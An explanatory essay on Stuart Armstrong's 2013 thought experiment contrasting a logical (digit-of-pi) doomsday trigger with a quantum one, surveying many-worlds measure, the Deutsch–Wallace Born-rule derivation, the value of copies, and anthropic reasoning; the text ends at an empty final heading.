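# Quantum versus logical bombs: Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment on two kinds of doomsday risk

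## Many worlds, measure and unknown mathematical facts: the ideas in place before 2013

In November 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked readers of the online forum LessWrong whether they would pay €5 to change what sets off a doomsday machine. Whether the machine goes off depends on an unknown digit of pi, so it will kill everyone either in every branch of a many-worlds universe or in none. If they paid, it would depend on a quantum event instead, and the machine would kill everyone in nine tenths of the branches.

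Someone who cannot compute the digit has a one-in-ten chance of surviving either bomb. Whether the €5 buys anything therefore depends on whether saving a tenth of a branching universe for certain is worth the same as a one-in-ten chance of saving all of it. Physicists, philosophers and LessWrong contributors had been debating most parts of that question since 1999.

### Branches and measure

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, which gives each possible result of a measurement a number, its amplitude. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, describe a quantum coin toss in which an experimenter, Alice, measures a particle's spin along one axis. The spin can come out up or down, and each result has the same amplitude, 1/√2. On the textbook account, the measurement produces one of the two results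 at random. The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, has no random step. In this interpretation, the equation that governs the particle also governs the detector and Alice, so the measurement ends with one Alice who has seen up and another who has seen down. The result leaves so many traces in the surroundings that the two parts of the wave function stop affecting each other, which physicists call decoherence. Each part is then a branch, a separate history with its own Alice.

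The measure of a branch is the square of its amplitude, so Alice's two branches have measure 1/2 each. The philosopher of physics David Wallace calls this quantity "weight" in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). Armstrong confusingly writes "measure squared" for what others call measure. A quantum coin can also be biased. Amplitudes of about 0.32 and 0.95, for example, give branches of measure 0.1 and 0.9, and Armstrong's quantum bomb requires a coin like that.

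"A tenth of the branches" means branches that hold a tenth of the measure. Counting branches gives no stable answer. Sebens and Carroll bring in a colleague, Bob, whose device measures a second particle only if Alice's came out up. That makes three branches, and Alice's particle is up in two of them. A person who gave every branch equal credence would put the chance of up at 1/2 before Bob's device acts and at 2/3 afterwards, though nothing has happened to Alice's particle in between. The three branches have measures of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so weighting them by measure keeps the chance of up at 1/2. Wallace goes further and denies that branches have a definite number, because branching is continuous and the count depends on how finely one divides the wave function.

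The Born rule equates the probability of a result with its measure. Textbooks present it as a postulate. In a many-worlds universe every result occurs, so it is not obvious what the probability refers to, or why anyone should bet according to it.

### Not knowing a digit of pi

Logical uncertainty is ignorance of a fact that mathematics already settles. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduces it with the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. That digit is far beyond those computed so far. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports a record of 314 trillion digits, or about 3 × 10^14, which took one server nearly 110 days. A person who cannot do the calculation has no reason to favour any value, and so gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10.

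That 1/10 does not come from any random process. Standard probability theory rules it out, because it assigns probability 1 to every provable statement, and a long enough calculation would prove the right digit. Yuan describes a solution that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues worked out three years after Armstrong's post. Their ideal reasoner only has to avoid bets that would let an efficiently computable bookmaker win without limit while risking a limited sum. Such a reasoner settles at about 1/10 for far-off digits, because at any other odds a bookmaker could keep winning.

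The important point for the bombs is that the digit is the same in every branch. Alice's two successors see different spins, but if both calculated the 10^100th digit of pi, they would get the same answer. If it is 7, no branch has any of the nine other values, even though a person had considered them possible.

LessWrong readers had already seen a digit of pi replace a coin toss in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). In the original puzzle, called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a coin and, if it lands one way, asks you for $100. If it had landed the other way, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would hand over the $100. One commenter on Nesov's version asked whether you would still pay if "the 10000th decimal digit of pi" were replaced by "the smallest non-negative integer", or just by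 "0". The outcome in which Omega gives you $10,000 was as impossible with the digit of pi as with 0, but the impossibility is harder to see with pi.

### Weighing branches one at a time

Total utilitarianism holds that the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone in it, so each life adds its own amount regardless of who else exists. This does not settle how to count people in different branches, but an obvious extension is to weight each life by the measure of its branch. A thousand people living in a tenth of the measure then count as much as a one-in-ten chance of a thousand people living in all of it. This is linear value, and under it neither bomb is better than the other.

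This conclusion does not depend on being a utilitarian. In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, the physicist David Deutsch (1999) set out to show that a rational person who believes quantum mechanics, but has never heard of the Born rule, will bet as if the rule were true. He considers games that pay out according to the result of a quantum measurement. The value of a game is the guaranteed payment the player would accept instead of playing. Deutsch assumes that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C) and that values are additive, so two payoffs in a row are worth their sum. He also assumes substitutability, which means that a player can swap part of a game for something of equal value without changing the value of the whole, and a zero-sum rule, which means that if one side of a bet is worth V, the other side is worth −V.

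Suppose a game has two results of equal amplitude, pays x on one and y on the other, and has value V. Subtracting x + y from both payoffs gives a new game that, by additivity, is worth V − x − y. The new game pays −y and −x, while the banker in the original game receives −x and −y. These are the same payoffs with the results swapped, and Deutsch treats the two games as the same because the amplitudes are equal. The banker's side is worth −V, so V − x − y = −V, and V is the average, (x + y)/2. Unequal amplitudes reduce to equal ones by further splitting. If one result has measure 0.1 and the other 0.9, a second measurement can divide the larger branch into nine. This leaves ten branches of equal measure, and the value of the game is 0.1x + 0.9y.

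Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, replied within months that the derivation fails because it contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace then spent a decade rebuilding the argument so that every assumption would be in plain view. Four of the axioms in his 2009 version do most of the work:

- **Ordering:** the agent can rank the available acts consistently.
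- **Branching indifference:** the agent does not care about a split that changes nobody's reward.
- **State supervenience:** preferences between acts depend only on the physical state in which the acts leave the agent's branch.
- **Diachronic consistency:** if the agent's successor in each branch will prefer one continuation to another, the agent already prefers the plan made up of the preferred continuations.

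Wallace illustrates the proof with two bets on an equal-amplitude measurement, one that pays on "plus" and one that pays on "minus". After the measurement, each successor erases the record of the result but keeps any reward. The two bets then leave the world in the same physical state, so by state supervenience the agent is indifferent between them. By branching indifference, the successors do not mind the erasure, so by diachronic consistency the agent before the split does not mind it either. The same technique shows that a reward on one branch of measure 2/3 is worth the same as that reward on two branches of measure 1/3 each. In general, two acts that give every reward the same total measure are equally good, and a standard construction of utilities then leads to the Born rule.

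Others later questioned the axioms. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) examines the concepts behind the proof, following an earlier paper that checked its formal steps. It argues that the proof does not show that it would be rational for people in a many-worlds universe to decide by the Born rule. It also discusses an older worry that the proof may be circular, because Wallace's use of decoherence may already rely on the Born rule.

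Wallace's theorem bears less directly on the two bombs than one might expect, because it ranks quantum bets against each other. When the only outcomes are life and death, it requires only that more surviving measure be better than less. A person with concave value, who values the first surviving tenth of the measure more than any later tenth, agrees with that. Disagreement appears when a bet depends on a digit of pi.

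Suppose a quantum event splits the world into ten branches of equal measure, numbered 0 to 9, with a bomb in each. Under one plan, each bomb explodes unless the unknown digit equals its branch's number, so exactly one branch survives whatever the digit is. Under a second plan, every bomb explodes unless the digit is 7, so all ten branches survive or none does. A person inside any single branch has a one in ten chance of survival under both plans, so she is indifferent between them if she considers only her own branch. If diachronic consistency is extended to this case, she must also be indifferent before the split, which is linear value. Someone who considers all ten branches together and prefers to save one for certain denies diachronic consistency. She might answer that her successors would also care about the other branches, but then she gives up state supervenience, which ties preferences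 to the state of one's own branch.

Wallace defends diachronic consistency on practical grounds. People branch at least trillions of times a second, and a person who was at odds with her own successors at every split could not carry out any plan. He allows that sending a single copy of oneself on a dangerous errand may be callous without being irrational, since the problem arises when such conflicts are everywhere. But a doomsday machine is one very unusual event, and a person could make an exception for it and still carry out her other plans. The practical defence therefore seems to give a reason against the exception without ruling it out.

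In *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), Wallace had already granted that contrived exceptions might exist. The paper is unpublished, and he keeps it online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it. In it he discusses a simpler principle, Dominance: if two futures branch in the same way and differ only in that one has an extra reward on some branch, the one with the extra reward is better. The philosopher Adam Elga had objected that a person might want variety. She might prefer being a physicist to being a musician, but like best of all to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others. Wallace did not share the intuition, and he thought that most such cases turn out not to be real counterexamples once one describes the options fully.

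His other exception is the quantum suicide argument. A selfish person is offered a bet that pays a fortune in a few branches and kills her instantly and painlessly in all the rest. According to the argument, she should take the bet because all her successors will be rich and she can ignore the branches in which she dies. This conflicts with Dominance, the principle that winning in every branch is better than winning in a few and dying in the others. Wallace was sceptical, and pointed out that the argument requires death to be instant and the person to care about nothing except her own feelings. Hardly anyone thinking about the end of humanity meets the second condition.

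### One copy for certain

The opposing intuition had its clearest statement on LessWrong in Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009). Omega tells you that you and all other humans live in a simulation. The universe contains 100 identical copies of it, all running the same deterministic program in perfect step, and the organisation that maintains the servers has almost run out of money. It has two options:

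- **A:** Shut down all but one copy. That copy will run until the universe ends, and the other 99 will instantly turn to dust.
- **B:** Stake the remaining money on a fair gamble at 99:1 odds. A win pays for all the servers to keep running; a loss means shutting down every copy.

Option B has a 1% chance of saving 100 copies, so each option saves one copy on average. The organisation, which follows a version of utilitarianism, is indifferent between them and was about to pick at random, but Omega lets you choose instead.

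Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would. He traces the preference to what he calls "identical copy immortality", the idea that extra copies of the same mind add little, and losing some of them matters little so long as one lives on. A commenter pointed out that your own copy has a 1% chance of surviving either way, but some copy is certain to survive under A, while the chance of that under B is only 1%. If there is even a small possibility that the survival of some copy matters in itself, A is better, without adding any risk to your own copy. Dai saw that this preference clashes with utilitarianism, which values each individual independently and sums the values, so the hundredth copy should count as much as the first.

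One commenter thought the preference for A might just be risk aversion. Another replied that people avoid risk with money because their first $100 does more for them than their last $100, and someone would still have to explain why a first simulation is worth more than a hundredth. A third commenter was willing to be indifferent. He wrote that the preference for A looks much weaker if somebody else is already running another 50 copies whose future is secure, and that such copies probably exist in a large enough universe.

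In *Quantity of Experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one shared experience. If they shared one, a second copy of a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing somebody would do no harm if an exact duplicate of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. An infinite universe probably contains every possible human brain state, so on the shared-experience view nobody in such a universe could ever cause any pain. Bostrom's argument counts against the idea that spare copies are worthless. It does not settle whether losing the last copy is a further loss beyond the experiences that end with it, and preferring A requires only that there is such a further loss.

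Copies in lockstep are also a special case, because people in different quantum branches see different things and soon lead different lives. A branch is therefore not simply a backup of its neighbour. Dai observed that the intuition does not extend fully to quantum branches, since people still mind dying even if they believe that versions of themselves live on elsewhere, but he had no theory of why.

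Earlier in 2009 he had raised a more technical doubt in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. Under the independence axiom, one of the foundations of expected utility theory, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. This makes sense when p is a probability about what the world is like, because only one possible world is actual and what would have happened in the others should not affect the choice. But p may instead express indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where in the world one is, or which of several copies one is. Then A and C both happen, and a person may well care about the combination.

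In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works, so you press C. The value of "I get vaccine A" depends on which vaccine your counterpart gets, and is higher if they get B.

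The same worry applies to quantum branches. Only one value of the digit of pi is actual, so the usual justification for independence holds for a logical bomb, but all the branches of a quantum bomb are actual. One commenter replied that the axiom is sound, and that if outcomes interact, someone has described them badly. In his post, Dai had considered a fuller description that treats what happens to both copies as a single outcome, so that the chance of being the original no longer affects the decision. Described this way, the quantum bomb has one certain outcome, with a tenth of the measure alive, and the independence axiom does not determine how much that outcome is worth.

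## Armstrong's choice of triggers in November 2013

Armstrong's post is a few paragraphs long, and he addresses it to a child. A madwoman has designed a machine that will end all life, painlessly and immediately. A supercomputer controls it and will calculate the 10^100th digit of pi. Everyone will die unless the digit is zero. The child's only option is to pay €5 for a quantum trigger, which would stop the machine in branches holding a tenth of the measure.

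### Who would pay

Someone who treats measure exactly as probability has no reason to pay, because the figure is one in ten either way. Armstrong expects strict total utilitarians to give this answer, and adds that they would even make the opposite swap, from a quantum trigger to a logical one, if somebody paid them €5. A commenter in the thread had talked with total utilitarians who were indifferent between the two triggers, or wanted to be.

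Armstrong thinks that most people would pay, if only because they are slightly unsure of their total utilitarianism. His post cites no survey, and a commenter asked which group "most people" referred to. His own reason is that risking the destruction of all humanity seems self-evidently much worse than cutting its measure to a tenth, which nobody could detect. The point about detection is weak, because the machine kills everyone instantly, so nobody would detect the end of the world either.

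A person who accepts the quantum suicide argument ignores the branches in which she dies, so she would pay for the new trigger however little measure it spared. Some LessWrong readers did accept the argument. In an earlier post there, *MWI, copies and probability*, the contributor Roko noted that quite a few people were "biting the quantum suicide bullet" in response to him. Rejecting the argument may also have drawbacks. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a philosophy paper, argues that believers in many worlds can tenably reject the related idea that one always experiences surviving, but that doing so has methodological and metaphysical drawbacks that fit badly with the spare version of the theory that Wallace and Carroll defend.

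A person can refuse to treat measure like probability without accepting every quantum suicide argument, though Armstrong writes as if she can't. If the value she assigns is a concave function of measure, for example, she would turn down a bet that left almost no survivors. Armstrong's next question makes sense only if there are people like her.

### The squeeze

Once somebody agrees to pay, Armstrong makes the offer worse. He lowers the measure that the quantum trigger saves to 1/20, then 1/1,000, then 1/10,000, while the logical trigger still leaves a one-in-ten chance that everyone lives. Anyone who does not want to fully accept quantum immortality has to refuse at some point, and Armstrong asks where that point is but does not answer.

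Some simple arithmetic makes the question more precise. Let V(q) be the value of humanity surviving in a share q of the measure, with V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1. The logical trigger gives a one-in-ten chance of full survival and a nine-in-ten chance of none, so it is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The quantum trigger leaves the share q for certain, so it is worth V(q). The break-even measure is the q at which V(q) = 0.1. Ignoring the €5, four ways of valuing survival give these results:

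| Value of a surviving share q | Value of a tenth | Break-even measure | Accepts 1/20? | Accepts 1/1,000? | Accepts 1/10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = q (linear) | 0.10 | 1/10 | No | No | No |
| V = √q (concave) | 0.32 | 1/100 | Yes | No | No |
| V = ln(1 + 1000q)/ln(1001) (more concave) | 0.67 | About 1/1,000 | Yes | Yes, just barely | No |
| V = 1 for any q above zero | 1.00 | None: no positive share is too small | Yes | Yes | Yes |

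So a person with concave value can stop without contradicting herself, but she has difficulty justifying where she stops. Nothing in the story favours √q over some other curve, and the logarithmic formula breaks even near 1/1,000 largely because it contains the number 1,000. Replacing that number with a million lowers the break-even measure to about 1/335,000.

By the same arithmetic, a slightly unsure utilitarian might pay €5 for the swap at the original tenth. Suppose she gives 99% credence to linear value and 1% to V = √q, and measures both on the same scale. The swap gains her nothing under linear value and 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22 under V = √q, so her expected gain is about 0.002. That is as good as raising the chance that everyone survives by 0.2 percentage points, which is a large benefit for €5.

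Doubts about the physics have a similar effect. If many worlds is false and quantum events are random, the quantum trigger gives everyone a chance q of living, which is worth q whatever the shape of V. A person with V = √q and 50% credence in many worlds therefore values the trigger at 0.5√q + 0.5q. This equals 0.1 when √q ≈ 0.171, so q is about 0.029, or 1/34. At the original q of 1/10, she still prefers the quantum trigger, as she would with any credence in many worlds above zero. This fits Armstrong's remark that believing many worlds might be correct is enough to make the deal tempting.

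Somebody who counts any survival as full survival also has reason to reject very small shares, but only if she strongly doubts many worlds. With 5% credence in many worlds, she breaks even at 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1, which is a share of 1/19. Once her credence passes 10%, the many-worlds case alone is worth more than the logical trigger, so she would accept any positive share.

### Should the interpretation of quantum mechanics matter?

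One commenter thought that something had "gone terribly wrong" if ethical decisions depend on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. The commenter argued that two theories that make the same predictions are versions of one theory, and that choosing between them should never change anyone's decision. The commenter also found it frightening that people would accept a higher chance of the world ending to rescue hypothetical people in unobservable universes. Someone replied that what had gone terribly wrong was that a person had built a universe-destroying bomb and was offering to make the outcome quantum.

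The objection implies that V must be linear. If quantum events are random, a trigger that spares q is worth q. For the decision to come out the same under many worlds, V(q) must equal q there too. The commenter saw this and called it a weak argument for total utilitarianism. Someone replied that total utilitarianism also has trouble with theories nobody can tell apart, and linked to two of Armstrong's posts. In one, the measure of our universe steadily falls, and in the other, *Another problem with quantum measure* (2013), it steadily rises. The commenter then conceded that total utilitarianism's success in the bomb case might be a coincidence.

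Another reader asked whether the objector would care if a colony ship survived its journey to a place beyond the cosmological horizon, from which no signal can ever return. The objector answered that people can watch the ship leave and have strong evidence that its passengers go on existing, but have no more evidence for parallel worlds than for invisible fairies who carry raindrops to the ground. A commenter on the other side replied that people can also observe the world before it splits. If many worlds is the best account of the physics, the commenter argued, survivors who remember a quantum bomb have evidence of the branches in which everyone died. The commenter also said that fairies add something to the mathematics of falling rain, whereas many worlds and its rivals share the same mathematics, so nobody can treat a single world as the default and demand extra justification only for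 many worlds.

The colony ship is a serious problem for the objector's principle. The theory that the ship carries on past the horizon and the theory that it vanishes there make the same predictions for everyone who stays at home. By the principle, they are therefore the same theory and should never lead to different decisions. Yet packing food would make sense only under the first. The natural answer is that the vanishing theory is needlessly complicated, but believers in many worlds argue in the same way against theories that add a collapse of the wave function.

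Commenters debated whether the interpretations can be tested. On some versions of the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional textbook view, the wave function of a sufficiently large system collapses to a single result. Many worlds puts no limit on the size of a system that can be in several states at once. An experiment that put something the size of a person into such a state would count against collapse at that scale, though isolating large systems is very hard. The objector doubted that such a result would establish that other branches exist. One commenter mentioned Bohmian mechanics, a rival without collapse in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. It does seem impossible to distinguish from many worlds by observation, so experiments could narrow the disagreement but probably not end it.

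### Survivors the story leaves out

A many-worlds universe should contain plenty of branches in which the madwoman never built her machine, and humanity survives in those branches whatever anyone pays. A commenter argued that if your universe is only one of a huge number, it makes little difference whether 90% of your branch dies or your branch has a 90% chance of dying.

One commenter replied that most consequentialist theories give little weight to universes you cannot affect. Another pointed out that this holds only under linear value. If you care a lot about whether humanity exists and less about how much of it exists, a secure population elsewhere makes the machine far less terrible. The effect is large. Suppose the machine threatens only 1% of the measure, and V = √q. The logical trigger is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × √0.99, and the quantum trigger is worth √0.991. The quantum trigger's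 advantage is about one millionth of the value of full survival, compared with 0.22 of that value when the machine threatens everything. When the threatened share is small, the advantage is roughly proportional to its square. Somebody who counts any survival as full survival has no reason to pay, because some survival is already certain.

Another reply concerned how choices in different branches add up. If people in many branches are working towards a common goal, and each gives up because her own situation is rare, every branch ends up worse. The choice depends on which available option is better, however small the effects. This is a good answer to somebody who is tempted to ignore small differences, but it does not help a person for whom the difference is exactly zero.

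To save the puzzle, one participant assumed that the machine can destroy all branches, not only ours. Another objected that this builds many worlds into the description of the bomb, when the point was to find out what difference believing in many worlds makes. A third read the post as granting many worlds for the sake of argument, which fits Armstrong's text better. The puzzle also requires the madwoman to choose the same digit in every branch. The commenter who mentioned branches without a machine also mentioned branches in which she chose a different one. If she made different digits safe in different branches, some branches would survive whatever pi turned out to contain, and the logical bomb would behave much like a quantum one.

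Another commenter pointed out that even the logical trigger in the original story would leave some survivors, because quantum events occasionally flip bits in a computer. In a tiny share of the measure, enough bits will flip for the supercomputer to report a zero when the true digit is something else, and those branches will survive. The reverse error will kill a few branches when the digit really is zero. Does the survival of that tiny share defeat the purpose of paying?

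The answer in the thread was that it depends on how low a measure you will tolerate. Suppose the errors spare one part in a trillion. With V = √q, that part is worth a millionth, and the choice hardly changes. But if any survival counts as full survival, the logical trigger is worth 1, and the person who was supposed to pay at any surviving measure should keep her €5. One commenter mentioned a possible way out, the "mangled worlds" hypothesis, in which branches of very low measure are unstable because larger neighbours contaminate them. If there is a minimum stable measure, the computer's errors may not save anyone after all. The commenter thought it hard to say whether there is one while nobody knows where the Born rule comes from in many worlds.

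A cheaper plan also came up: let a quantum random number generator decide whether to pay, so that you pay in only, say, 1% of the measure. Some people are then sure to survive, and the average price falls to a hundredth. This suits someone who only wants humanity to exist somewhere, provided that each branch's machine affects only its own branch. For someone with V = √q, the plan is worse than always paying. If the digit is not zero, only a tenth of that 1% survives. Across both cases, the plan's expected value is about 0.13, compared with 0.32 for always paying.

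### Why the mechanism might matter

One reader found it "weird to care about the exact mechanism" when you do not know the digit, though you would of course have a preference if you did. When the digit is unknown, this reader wanted to weight and add up possible worlds in the same way as quantum branches. This view extends linear value to logical uncertainty and is close to what the Deutsch–Wallace argument recommends for quantum bets.

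The reader has a point about any one person's prospects, but the trigger also determines whether all the branches share the same fate. Similarly, parents who take separate flights don't make either flight safer, but they make their children less likely to lose both parents and more likely to lose only one. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to lose both parents than one.

A reply to the same reader contained a version of the question without quantum mechanics. Is a 90% chance of total extinction, along with the destruction of the universe, equivalent to killing nine tenths of the human race and destroying nine tenths of the universe? The reader preferred the certain loss, reasoning that going from nobody to a tenth of the people is a bigger improvement than going from a tenth to all of them. This implies that a tenth of humanity is worth over half of the whole, which is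 true under the logarithmic formula in the table but not under √q. Preferring the certain loss only requires thinking that a tenth of humanity is worth more than a tenth of the whole.

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter used a similar case to ask what quantum mechanics had to do with the puzzle. In this case, humanity lives on ten planets, and you can either accept a 9/10 chance, depending on an unknown mathematical fact, that everyone dies, or destroy nine of the planets for certain. The second option also destroys 90% of the uninhabited planets, to limit future growth by the same proportion. The commenter saw no ethically relevant difference between this choice and Armstrong's.

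One reply gave two differences between the planets and quantum branches. The planets definitely exist, whereas the other branches exist only if many worlds is true, so Armstrong's version forces people to assign that theory a probability. Planets can also communicate, which would have massive long-term effects. A sole surviving planet would lose nine sources of ideas and help that a branch never had. Another participant accepted the point but thought the two cases otherwise similar, apart from the intuitions they tend to provoke.

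That similarity is open to question. Wei Dai, whose 2009 case of the 100 simulations had raised the same choice, described the difficulty in a summary that Roko added to *MWI, copies and probability*. Many people value extra copies of themselves in other quantum branches but not elsewhere in space, and they think they should value both kinds the same way. They have to give up at least one of these three views. Giving up the first leads to quantum immortality. Giving up the third makes their values look arbitrary, because there seems to be no morally relevant difference between the copies.

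The reader who preferred killing nine tenths of the human race for certain was not sure that the preference carried over to branches of a multiverse. People choose between futures for one universe every day and have well-developed intuitions about them, but they rarely think about which multiverse they would rather live in. The reader also said that Armstrong had assumed concave value for a multiverse without arguing for it, and that rejecting the utilitarian view leads to the strange trades of the squeeze.

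Armstrong replied that he thought value was concave across the branches, partly because they contain so many almost identical people, but that he had written the post more to get people's reactions than to push a particular theory. His reason also distinguishes the quantum case from the planet case, which the thread had treated as alike. Ten planets hold ten different populations, so destroying nine kills people who have no near-duplicates on the tenth. Somebody who discounts duplicates could pay for the quantum trigger and still be indifferent about the planets.

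## Changing measure and the evidence of survival: Armstrong's companion cases and later work

In two other posts from 2013, Armstrong tested linear value on universes whose measure changes over time. The first universe is in a false vacuum, where space is not in its lowest energy state. At any moment, some region may tunnel into a lower state, creating a bubble that expands and destroys all matter and life. In a many-worlds universe, this happens in some branches but not others. Armstrong supposes the vacuum is so unstable that the measure of the surviving branches falls by a factor of a trillion every second. People in those branches would see nothing unusual. But someone who treats measure as probability must value a pleasure one second away at a trillionth of the same pleasure now, so almost all the value she can still create lies in the present.

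*Another problem with quantum measure* considers the opposite case. Armstrong imagines a vast number of universes in chaotic states, some of which tunnel into exactly our universe's state, so that our measure grows by 50% a day. After 30 days it has grown by a factor of 1.5^30, or about 190,000, so a pleasure a month away counts for that many times more than the same pleasure today. Someone who values outcomes in proportion to their measure should then save endlessly, because a brief smile on the last human's face would be worth more than all the happiness of the trillions who came before.

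A concave value function reduces the problem but does not remove it. With V = √q, value in the first universe still falls by a factor of a million every second, and in the second universe, a pleasure 30 days away still counts about 440 times as much as one today. The two cases are therefore awkward for almost anyone who gives measure some weight, not only for total utilitarians.

### Living with a falling measure

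Armstrong lists four responses to the unstable vacuum. One is to accept the conclusion and hurry. Another is to care only about the proportion of good to bad among branches that have not collapsed. He finds this arbitrary, and wonders whether someone with this view would let random quantum bits determine an AI's values, provided the AI killed everyone immediately if the values came out wrong. A third is to deny that measure works like probability and to value each branch separately. But people formed their preferences in a single branch, and it is unclear how to extend those preferences to all the others.

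Armstrong called the fourth response cheating. However strong the evidence for collapse, it could be wrong. Suppose a person gives a stable vacuum one chance in 10^36. After three seconds, the measure of the collapsing universe has fallen to 10^−36, and from then on nearly all the expected measure is in the stable one, so she can plan as usual. This works only if she starts counting measure from a time in the past. If she sets today's measure at 1 under both theories, the next three seconds outweigh any realistic future. A commenter thought the change to normal planning would have come long ago, since the universe is billions of years old. Armstrong also worried that such a person would accept absurd bets that the next piece of evidence will show no collapse, because if she lost, she would probably be in a universe of tiny measure anyway.

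With a growing measure, the same doubt makes things worse, because if someone gives the growth theory one chance in a trillion, it will dominate her calculations after about 68 days. Armstrong agreed with a commenter who compared this to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises such an enormous reward that even a tiny chance of receiving it outweighs everything else.

One reader pointed out that ordinary radioactive decay, as in Schrödinger's cat, raises the first problem without an exotic vacuum. Another reader imagined you in a locked room with a cake and a vial of deadly gas. The vial breaks in half of the remaining measure every minute, and you would enjoy the cake slightly more if you waited ten minutes. Under linear value you should eat now, because only 1/1,024 of the measure will be left after ten minutes. One participant preferred to wait, whether the risk came from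 a quantum vial or from coin flips, and argued that choices matter only if one survives to see their results. Somebody objected that a person who will die tomorrow still cares how she spends today, and a year later the participant largely conceded.

The cake example makes steep discounting seem less strange. With ordinary coin flips, most people would eat the cake at once. The unstable vacuum case seems absurd mainly because we would have to start hurrying after billions of years of apparent stability.

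The main objection to the growing universe case was that total measure has no physical meaning. It is a free parameter that physicists set to 1, so doubling it in the equations changes nothing in the world. Armstrong answered that our universe was gaining measure relative to all the others. The objection therefore works only against uniform growth. It does not apply to the unstable vacuum, where the total stays the same while measure passes from living branches to dead ones.

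Another commenter argued that even a growing share gives no reason to save. Suppose a person with measure M can have 4 units of pleasure now or 3 units later, and chance tunnelling will add 10M to each of the two possible futures whatever she does. The added measure contributes 30M either way, so choosing now gives 34M, waiting gives 33M, and she should choose now. Armstrong replied that his model multiplies the measure of every branch. Waiting then gives 3 × 11M = 33M, compared with 4M for choosing now.

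### Rescaling the survivors

The obvious fix is to divide, at every moment, by the total measure of the branches that still contain people, so that the measures of those branches always add up to 1. One commenter suggested a law of physics with this effect, under which any branch that tunnels disappears and the remaining branches return to a total measure of 1. A pleasure then has the same weight today, in a second and in a month, which removes both oddities.

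Unfortunately, rescaling also removes the harm of the quantum bomb. The bomb leaves a tenth of the measure alive, and rescaling turns that tenth into 1, so the result is as good as having no bomb. With rescaling, even a bomb that spared only one part in a trillion would count as harmless.

No rule that depends only on the surviving measure can avoid this. The unstable vacuum leaves a tenth of the measure after a twelfth of a second, and the quantum bomb also leaves a tenth. Anyone who wants to ignore the first loss and count the second must find some other difference between them. Including the dead branches in the total does not provide one, because the bomb then counts as a loss again, but so does every second in the unstable vacuum.

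A more promising rule rescales only for losses that nobody can prevent. The vacuum's decay then drops out of the calculation, while a bomb that somebody could stop still counts. But under this rule, an offer you are going to refuse can change when you should eat the cake, even though it should make no difference. If nobody can disarm the vial, you should wait the ten minutes. If somebody then offers to disarm it for a price you would never pay, the loss becomes preventable, and you should eat at once.

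### What a survivor can infer

Suppose someone is still alive once the time for the machine to go off has passed. She knows that the trigger was either logical or quantum, gave each a probability of 1/2 beforehand, and knows that each left a one-in-ten chance of survival. What should she now believe about the trigger?

Philosophers have two main rules for treating one's own existence as evidence, and Armstrong (2017) defines both in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were randomly picked from all the observers who might exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you keep the ordinary probability of each world you could be in, then reason as if you were randomly picked from the members of your reference class who actually exist there. Your reference class is the group of observers among whom you count yourself.

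The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, the self-sampling assumption gives heads a probability of 1/2, because she was certain to wake either way. The self-indication assumption gives heads 1/3, because it treats the three possible awakenings as equally likely.

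The bomb has a logical trigger and the digit is lucky with probability 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, in which case all of the measure survives. It has a quantum trigger with probability 1/2, in which case a tenth of the measure survives. Weighting each case by its surviving measure gives 1/20 for both, so a survivor should still consider the two triggers equally likely. If the weighting counts only whether anyone survives, the weights are 1/20 and 1/2, and the probability of a quantum trigger rises to 10/11.

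The self-indication assumption gives even odds if observers count in proportion to their measure. The self-sampling assumption gives 10/11 if the reference class contains only survivors. If it contains everyone who was alive just before the machine acted, a random member survives for certain in the lucky logical case and with probability 1/10 in the quantum case, so the odds are even again. Armstrong notes that self-sampling tends to give answers closer to those of self-indication as the reference class grows.

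Wilson (2017), in *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, describes a problem with counting observers instead of weighting them by measure. If every branch splits in two each second, there are more branches at any moment than at all earlier moments put together. A person who thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in this tree should therefore expect to be very near its end. The self-indication assumption cancels this effect by favouring theories with more people in them, but it may then favour many worlds over any single-world theory before anyone does an experiment. Weighting by measure avoids the problem because a split adds no measure.

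The choice also affects what you can infer about danger from having survived. A commenter on the unstable vacuum case imagined being told that somebody had just pressed a button that might have halved your measure. If the prior odds that the button worked are even, weighting by measure raises the probability that it failed to 2/3, while counting only whether anyone survives leaves it at 1/2.

Sebens (2015) asks a similar question about GRW theory, in which wave functions collapse at random. If collapses are rare enough, the theory begins to resemble many worlds, except that each collapse destroys branches along with the people in them. Sebens argues that our continued survival is evidence against our living in such a universe. Someone who considered only whether anyone survives would find this evidence much weaker, since every collapse leaves some branch intact.

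### Choices in place of probabilities

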